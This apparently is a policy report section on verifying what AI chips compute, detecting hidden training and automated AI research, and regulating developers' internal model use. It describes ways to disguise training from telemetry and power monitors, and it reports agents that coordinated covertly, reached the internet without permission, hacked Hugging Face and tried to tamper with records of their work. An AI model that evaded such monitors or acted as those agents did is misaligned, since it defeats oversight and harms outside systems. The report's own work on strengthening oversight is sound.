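A location check can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, which helps enforce export controls, but it can't show what the chip is computing. If a company switches its chips from serving customers to running research, they stay in the same building and the check gives the same result.

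### Is it training a model or running one?

To answer a question, a model runs a forward pass, in which data flows through the network to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update that applies those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The backward pass and update leave traces in a chip's power draw, memory use and data traffic.

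Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise those traces. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as temperature, power draw and memory in use. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

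The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy against kinds of disguise it hadn't seen before. Its accuracy was only 43% to 87% against the hardest ones, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When a disguise spread training over several chips, the classifier detected it at least 99.6% of the time. This is encouraging for monitoring large training runs, which need many chips.

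The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip protects its counters from tampering and signs its reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for timing and memory signals that would still reveal GPU activity when inspectors can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

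A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognise. They also tested four ways to disguise training, each of which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule specifically for detecting the parameter update raised that to at least 98%.

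Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a monitor that learns only from examples of permitted work and flags anything else. On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically in three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

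An alarm from this monitor signals undeclared work, which may be ordinary scientific computing rather than training. The monitor also depends heavily on its reference recordings of permitted work. When the recordings came from a few minutes of one session, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If the recordings are incomplete or already contain training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure, so inspectors have to keep testing it with known examples. In Kimpson's tests, the permitted work was one small model reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle. A research company would have to make new recordings every time its researchers tried something new.

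A single meter for a whole building is less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm in five-minute windows. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two readings a second. With the most effective disguise, 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day, but in small-scale tests that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

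Those detection rates come from simulated power data, and any load with a similar rhythm can trigger the meter. The meter is also of limited use for detecting software-led research, because the method treats smaller training and fine-tuning jobs as innocent background. The simulated site always runs eight of these jobs, which together use a tenth of the AI power, and a company's research experiments would look much like them.

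Power draw is also a poor guide to how much computation a chip did, because the energy an operation needs depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter and a confirmed number format couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of declared capacity.

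The bound falls to 34% if inspectors can re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet confirm. It falls to 5.9% with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. At a site as large as Abilene, 5.9% would still be the computing power of about 60,000 H100s, whereas half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took eight H100s or fewer.

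A government could try to make large training runs impractical, instead of watching for them, by limiting the links between chips. One proposal that Ansari describes would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte a second. Chips with such limits don't exist, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limit would constrain research even less, since an experiment that fits on one server doesn't use the restricted links.

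### Which model is it running?

Knowing that a chip is running a model doesn't tell an inspector whether it is an old customer-service model or an unreleased one that does research. The main proposal for settling this combines signed logs with partial re-computation. According to Ansari, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023 from an earlier method for proving how someone had trained a model. For a training run it would work as follows:

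1. Software built into the chip saves the model's weights at intervals and computes a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes.
2. The chip stores the hashes or sends them to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, and the developer supplies the weights, data and code behind the logged segments.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs those segments, and the inspectors compare the results with the hashes.

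Inspectors need to re-run only a small sample if the cheating is widespread. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95. If only 0.01% are false, inspectors need about 30,000 checks for the same chance. The method is much better at exposing a large secret training run than at exposing a few small experiments. Ansari considers the method to be at the research stage because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

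Checking a model's answers is easier, though rounding complicates it. How a computer rounds numbers depends on the order of its operations, so two runs of the same model can differ slightly, and an inspector may be unable to tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or a false report. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, with common Nvidia setups, an inspector can reproduce an output exactly if the operator has recorded the type of chip, the exact weights and how the model was divided among chips. With some software, the operator must also record how many requests the chip handled together. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could then check enough samples, however many answers the operator produces.

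*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The provider records hashes of the data passing between blocks of the model's layers, and a customer can later have a secure processor re-run any part of the computation they choose.

These checks confirm that declared work happened as described, but they can't show that the chip did nothing else in between. Inspectors would need to pair them with a sensor or a reliable count of the chip's operations.

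A chip with an approved-model list would refuse to load any model not on the list. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks such a list should name permitted models rather than forbidden ones, because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model can't do research. The chip would have to prove which model it had loaded, and Scher notes that a comparable technology, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record. The list would also have to be strict to be useful, because a general coding model that helps a bank's programmers can also help an AI company's researchers. Most businesses would want such a model approved.

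Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these checks in one device. A separate "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations, record hashes, enforce a list of permitted models and erase its secret keys if someone broke in. *Part III* of a series on the technology (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains what rival countries would need before they trusted it: a design that each side had reviewed or helped to create, oversight of the factories, and thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand.

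All this would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers started now, enough chips would have them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An acceleration that has already begun, like Anthropic's, could be over by then. Network taps and power sensors would probably be ready sooner, because operators could add some versions to existing chips.

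### Is the work AI research?

A chip's power draw does not reliably show whether it is being used for research, because "research" describes the purpose of a computation. An AI system that designs experiments for its developer is running a model, just like one that plans a customer's holiday. The same model on the same chip can do both tasks within a minute.

Experiments are no easier to recognise. One might train a small model for an hour, another might compare two ways of splitting up text, and a third might only test an existing model. Most of their code is ordinary too. A program that fine-tunes a model for a hospital can share nearly all its code with one that tests a new training method, except for the few lines that define the new method.

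Reinforcement learning also mixes training and inference. The model's attempts at a task are inference, and the update that rewards the good ones is training. A company can alternate between the two on the same chips or run them on separate chips. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their tests in the main text of their paper. Their classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's both did worst on training mixed with a lot of inference, so reinforcement learning might be hard to label even when a company isn't trying to disguise it.

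Scher accordingly expects that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity. A ban on all new training would be the exception. For anything narrower, inspectors have to look at the content of the work, and Scher describes three ways to do so:

- An AI system reads all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a company and reports anything that looks like restricted research. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review covers everything and that nobody can trick the reviewing system.
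- Classifiers read the prompts, outputs and tool use of models in operation. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses. Adding AI research to the list would be fairly simple, but proving to outsiders that no model escapes the classifier would be difficult.
- Companies submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters, and reviewers check whether it contains new methods relevant to frontier AI.

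The third is the most promising for slowing software progress because reviewers don't have to recognise research while it is happening. Someone may discover a method on a few unmonitored chips, but they need a large cluster to benefit much from it, and large clusters are the easiest to find and monitor. The argument is strongest for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. It is weaker for improvements that work just as well in small models or that help a finished model without further training.

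Less monitoring could be enough for a government that only wants to know how a company divides its chips between customers and research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to record hashes of the traffic without revealing its content. Because answers to customers leave the data centre, while much of an internal research agent's output may stay inside, inspectors could compare the volume of outgoing answers with the computing that a company says it uses for customers. The comparison would be rough, because models also generate long chains of reasoning that customers never receive.

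### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a government licenses a group of chips only for running models, not training them. Operators run 100,000 jobs a month on these chips, and 100 of the jobs are secretly training. The government screens every job with a classifier that has Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, which this example applies to whole jobs for simplicity.

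The classifier catches 98.9% of the 100 forbidden jobs, or about 99. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the 99,900 permitted jobs, which makes 3,057 false alarms. Inspectors receive 3,156 alarms, and about one in 32 is correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of jobs that break the rules, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags.

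| Forbidden jobs among 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3% |

If an inspector needs two hours to look into each alarm, each month's 3,156 alarms take about 6,300 hours, or three and a half years of one person's work. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the published figure. If the forbidden jobs are disguised and the classifier catches only 43% of them, inspectors get 43 correct alarms and still have 3,057 false ones.

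A classifier for AI research would probably have higher error rates than one for training, because research is a much vaguer category. AI companies also do a lot of research, so the main difficulty there would be separating permitted from restricted research.

Continuous monitoring multiplies the alarms further. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. (One alarm is too few to establish the rate, and chips working on the same job might raise theirs together.)

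A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. One with the same error rates but independent errors would leave about 98 correct alarms and 94 false ones. Another classifier reading the same power signal would repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so reviewing the job's code would be a better choice.

Inspectors can also watch for longer before they act. In the simulation, the building meter added up evidence from successive five-minute windows and raised three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer helps more with frontier training runs, which last for months, than with small experiments, which may be over in an hour.

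### Small clusters and trade secrets

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Covering smaller activities would require more precise methods and intrude on minor data centres and even home computers. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but they expect a flexHEG system to govern the most powerful models.

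This is a reasonable compromise for large training runs but leaves a serious gap for research. By the earlier estimate, one eight-chip server could run 80 copies of a capable model, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Much larger sites can also escape notice. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its power use doesn't distinguish it from other facilities of that size.

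How much the gap matters depends on the policy. A worldwide ban on certain research would fail if people could continue it on hidden servers. Hidden servers are less of a problem for a government that wants to track an acceleration at a few leading companies, because those companies' chips are in known buildings and the companies have little reason to move their main research to a handful of secret servers. The government would still have to work out what the known chips are doing, which requires access to the companies' secrets.

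The checks that best protect secrets reveal the least about research. Power draw and temperature contain no code or customer data, so a cloud provider could share these readings without exposing its clients' work. Hashes are nearly as safe, unless inspectors want to re-run a computation, in which case they need the weights and data themselves. Code review exposes a company's most valuable ideas, and monitoring prompts involves reading what customers write, including medical questions and business plans. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

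Scher suggests automated reviewers that report only possible violations and pass cases to a person when necessary. This would protect customers fairly well, since most of their prompts have nothing to do with AI research. It would protect developers less, because an algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code. A rival could learn where to look just from a report that a company's latest training run uses a new update rule.

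## Which policy tools act on the developer rather than the chip?

A government can legally require an AI company to report how it uses AI in research, let auditors in, or meet safety conditions before going further. These duties apply whether the company's gains come from chips or from algorithms. They also reach the people who know the purpose of the computing work they assign, which sensors on a chip can't reveal. The duties work only if the company is honest or the inspectors are good enough to catch it when it isn't.

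### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for basing duties on a company's size or role rather than a model's training compute. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

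The idea comes from banking, where many rules apply to the bank as a whole because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. American regulators, by contrast, approve drugs one product at a time, because what a drugmaker does later doesn't usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. If a company uses a flawed model to build its next models or guard its computers, the flaw can spread well beyond the original model.

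Policy tools that act on the developer suit software-led progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could roughly predict how capable the next model would be as long as progress came from ever larger pre-training runs. They can predict much less when gains come from better methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example that a compute threshold handles badly. A company uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design and stays below the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a covered model invented its design, and whether the models it helps to design are covered too. They don't have to decide this if the rule applies to the company. Such a rule can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poorly guarded algorithmic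 secrets or hundreds of small models working together.

Research spending is a reasonable trigger because AI systems that do research, and the experiments they run, need chips that cost money. Anthropic's R&D compute cost about $4.1 billion in 2025, four times the sample threshold. But the trigger would probably not cover MiniMax and Zhipu. By Epoch AI's figures, the two together spent less than $700 million on all compute that year, yet Zhipu publishes the weights of strong models.

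Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach wouldn't be enough if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. Better algorithms bring that situation closer, so a spending threshold is no better than a compute threshold at covering a fixed level of danger. The advantage of a spending threshold is that it keeps covering the leading companies, including their work between large training runs.

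A government could instead regulate any company whose models show dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

### What the laws require for internal use

California and New York base their rules on both compute and revenue. A developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, and most duties apply only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This leaves two gaps if software drives the acceleration. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could be exempt from most duties, however fast its research goes. The duties on internal use cover only "frontier models", so a company may have no such duties for a research model trained below the threshold, even if that model does most of the company's research.

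Where the state laws do apply, they explicitly cover internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, is nearly identical on this point. In Europe, the duties come from the AI Act and a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply.

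| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use trigger duties? | Yes | Yes | Probably, though the Act doesn't say so expressly |
| Regular reports | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | A high-level safety framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
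| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |
| Main uncertainty | When internal use becomes "extensive" | The same | How far the research exemptions reach |

Kwon and Casper (2026) find in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies keep a lot of discretion under all of these rules. Neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a company to review its risk assessments. Companies also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. A company could assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day and give it new tools throughout February without any single change seeming important enough to report. The state regulators receive summaries instead of test data and have no independent way to check them.

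Quarterly summaries would also be slow if AI progress accelerated severely. GovAI calculates that if companies fully automated AI research and there were no other bottlenecks, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Each quarterly summary would then cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Neither state treats faster research as an incident, even if a company's research becomes five times as fast. Companies have to report deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

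The laws also leave companies to set their own safety standards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't prescribe a standard for what they disclose. A company is legally required to follow the framework it publishes, but it may rewrite that framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

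New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent $3 million on R&D compute about every six and a half hours in 2025, so the fines alone are unlikely to change what a leading company does.

Legislators considered stronger checks that did not make it into the final laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, and New York's original bill required developers to hire outside auditors. New York's regulator can still add requirements by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law specifically lets the regulator consider additional reporting duties. The regulator could perhaps use this power to ask for figures on automated research without waiting for a new law.

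### The dispute over Europe's research exemptions

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts "into service", including for its own use. Two exemptions could still exclude internal research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's scientific exemption is narrow. The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, so an AI agent that helps build a company's next commercial model wouldn't qualify. The Act covers general-purpose models only when a company places them "on the market", so a critic could object that it excludes internal models. Apollo Research answers that under Recital 97, part of the Act's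 explanatory text, a model counts as on the market once it is part of a system in service. A research agent with tools and access to company code is such a system. This reading seems sound for most automated research, but Apollo Research calls the question open.

Testing is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In the OpenAI case, according to GovAI, about 1,200 internal agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

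The European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption exempts such tests. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

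As Apollo Research reads the Act, tests of a model that nobody uses yet are exempt, but once staff rely on the model for their daily work, it is in service and the Act applies. The Act doesn't settle where testing ends, so a company could try to describe a working research agent as still in testing.

### Federal practice in the United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI later limited the initial release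 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* likewise says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The framework applies to releases, whatever its legal status. A company that uses its best research model only internally has nothing to submit, and if the framework can delay a release, the company has one more reason not to release the model.

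Companies already had reasons to keep models that can do AI research internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reasons they mentioned most often were the wish to keep an advantage over competitors and the shortage of compute, since a company can't use the same compute for customers and its own research at once. But companies also need revenue, and they lose some by holding back a good product.

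The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, comes closer to regulating the developer, though its commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

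| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach models that stay inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Binding, New York's from January 2027 | Yes, if the model and company are large enough |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Probably, outside the research exemptions |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Partly |
| June framework | Voluntary on paper, though the government has also used binding export controls | No |
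| September Accord | Voluntary | Possibly, depending on what the auditors may see |

The United Kingdom is also developing standards. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. These practices are not law, but auditors could use them as a standard.

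### Auditors, safety conditions and the power to pause

GovAI's September 2026 paper has the broadest set of proposals aimed at developers. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper shows that some senior people inside the companies want governments to prepare. But most of the proposals are things policymakers "should consider", so the list isn't evidence that the companies would accept them all.

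To monitor automated research, governments would require standard reports from companies and could place auditors inside them. Two American precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. Unlike METR, which needed Anthropic's invitation, an embedded auditor would have a legal right to the records and could notice within days that a company had moved chips from serving customers to research. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally.

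Governments could slow or steer research by setting conditions for continuing it. For example, a company might have to show that it monitors its research agents effectively before giving them more compute or freedom. GovAI also suggests requiring some automated research to take place on isolated networks. Isolation might have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it also cuts agents off from online software and information they would normally use.

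Officials would work with AI companies and data centre operators to prepare procedures for pausing a dangerous experiment without shutting down the whole site. They would need to identify the right job among thousands, which is possible from the company's own records but not from power readings. The authority to pause a job would therefore work best where auditors are already inside the company.

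GovAI warns that governments could abuse such powers. A government could, for instance, use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, though an appeal that takes months is of limited use to a company whose rivals are advancing quickly.

### A speed limit on capabilities

GovAI also proposes a speed limit that would cap how much more capable AI may become within a set period. The paper mentions the limit only in a clause and doesn't say how to measure the growth. A working rule would need a measure, a period, a starting level and a consequence for exceeding the limit.

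Suppose the regulator uses an index that combines many tests, and the best model's score has been rising by 12 points a year. A limit of twice that pace allows 12 points in any six months. If the best model scored 150 in January, no company may use a model that scores above 162 before July. The ceiling is the same for every company because if each could improve only by a fixed amount over its own last model, followers could never catch up and the rule would protect the leader.

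| What the limit measures | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on many tests | Counts gains from chips, algorithms and better tools | One dangerous skill can jump while the average barely moves |
| Length of the tasks a model can complete | Closely related to the ability to do research | Imprecise, as METR's wide intervals show |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Measures software progress directly | Ignores gains from more chips; published estimates vary widely |

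An average can hide a large gain in one area. If the index averages ten tests and a new model gains 60 points in biology but nothing elsewhere, its overall score rises by only 6 points, half of what the rule allows. Separate limits for dangerous skills would help, but each one needs its own reliable test.

Measurement error is a problem even with good data. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.1 to 2.9, so with a limit of 2, the company could be well within the law or far outside it. A regulator could avoid arguments over measurement by fixing the method in advance, but companies would then know exactly what to optimise for. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed described this as an inherent tension, because a more concrete limit is less closely connected to the risk it is supposed to address.

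A company could also make its models look weaker than they are by testing them with little inference compute or poor tools, then giving its own researchers more compute and better tools. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test each model with the tools and compute that the company's staff use.

A speed limit is easier to apply to a model's use than to its training, because nobody knows a model's exact score until it has been trained. But if the limit covers only use, a company could keep finished models and new methods in reserve. If the government later lifted the limit, years of progress could arrive at once. Until then, a thief might steal a model that the company itself wasn't allowed to use.

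These problems matter less if the limit is high. No available measure can reliably distinguish 1.9 times the old pace from 2.1 times, but a tenfold acceleration would be hard to miss or dispute. A speed limit could therefore be used to halt extreme acceleration, though it would be a poor tool for fine control.

The 25 researchers who took part in Field and colleagues' study were divided on "red lines", their term for limits that should trigger a major response. Several doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Others worried that a limit set too early would block useful progress, while one set too late would be useless. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

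The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic began, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Slowing down by agreement

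A company may want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't. An agreement between them could solve this, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, because customers then get less or pay more. An agreement to delay better models could break that rule even if its purpose is safety.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will need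 more than public statements, because executives can share an opinion without having made an agreement. But the suit may make companies more cautious about meeting at all.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That position makes sense when companies only want to exchange safety information. Regulators can state in guidance that companies may share incident reports and test results but not prices or product plans, and they can revise the guidance as they learn more. An exemption removes legal liability, so companies might use it to protect deals that have little to do with safety.

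Guidance is less useful for an actual agreement to slow down. It describes how regulators intend to enforce the law, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, because each company would be complying with it instead of making a deal with its rivals, but passing one would take longer than reaching a private agreement.

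### Cost, capture, secrecy and small developers

Oversight of developers needn't be expensive. Four assessments a year on the scale of METR's at Anthropic, for each of the six companies in the Accord, would need about 13 full-time people. Finding enough people with the right skills is probably harder than paying them. With safety conditions and speed limits, as with rationing, delay is a bigger drawback than expense. Reporting and audits do little to slow research, which is a reason to start with them.

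Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI but face severe limits in regulating its development at the global frontier, partly because compliance is hard to verify. The argument is strongest between rival countries. Within one country, an auditor can read a company's records and question its staff, and the law can punish those who lie.

Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they examine. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, so a strict one could lose a client. New York's law suggests a better way to fund oversight. Large developers each pay a proportionate share of the cost of the regulator's office, and no single company can withdraw its money. But auditors and companies still recruit from the same small pool of experts, which is how METR's possible conflict of interest arose.

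The executive branch is considering a different institution, a self-regulatory organisation run by the industry under a government agency. The Cato Institute argues that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks, and points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which does similar work in the securities industry. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government agency, but critics expect that the industry will capture it or that its rules will stifle development. Lawfare, in an article on its design, replies that every regulatory scheme has these risks, and that careful internal rules and a strong supervising agency can limit both. Under that design, frontier developers would have to join, the rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

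Companies have a fair concern about secrecy, and the state laws let them redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Reports to regulators on internal use are exempt from public-records laws. These protections also prevent outsiders from checking the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment shows. Embedded auditors could help by examining sensitive material at the company and reporting only their conclusions, though readers would still have to trust the auditors.

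A high spending threshold should place little burden on small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it also keeps regulators from spreading their limited expertise over companies that pose little risk. A large company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries, but American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. A small company that discovers a much better method is a harder case, because it would stay outside the rules until its spending reached the threshold.

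## Can algorithms and model weights be kept from spreading?

A better training method is useful to anyone who learns it, including rivals who did none of the research. Huawei's Horinger campus has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. If its engineers learned a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, they could train models that used to take 810,000 H100s, which is most of the computing power at the Stargate site in Abilene. Export controls on chips wouldn't prevent this, because the method can spread without any chips crossing a border.

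The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough value for such a secret. A leader with seven times the compute was about eight months ahead, assuming that every year the required compute falls tenfold and the follower's chips double. If the leader also has a secret method that makes its compute ten times as effective, its advantage in effective compute is 70-fold and the lag grows to 17 months, but a leak would bring the lag back to eight.

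Secrecy can also slow followers more gradually, because part of that tenfold yearly fall comes from learning what the leaders did. If better secrecy slowed the fall to fivefold a year, followers' lag would grow from eight months to ten. Halving the follower's chips would add only slightly more.

Secrecy matters less when progress comes from hardware, because nobody can copy a data centre. A thief with a small cluster would also gain less from stealing methods that help most in large training runs, as the transformer does.

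### Ideas, code, data and weights

An AI company has four things to protect, and they spread in different ways. The sizes and durations in the table are approximate.

| What can spread | Typical size | How it gets out | How long secrecy tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A sentence to a few pages | Conversation, job changes, papers, hints in a released product | Often only months |
| Code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Insiders or hackers copy it | Longer, but rivals who know the idea can write their own |
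| Training data and environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) | Gigabytes to tens of terabytes | Theft, shared suppliers, distillation | Possibly years, though distillation can recreate part of it |
| Trained weights | Hundreds of gigabytes | Theft, leak or deliberate release | Until one copy gets out |

Ideas are the hardest to keep from spreading. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

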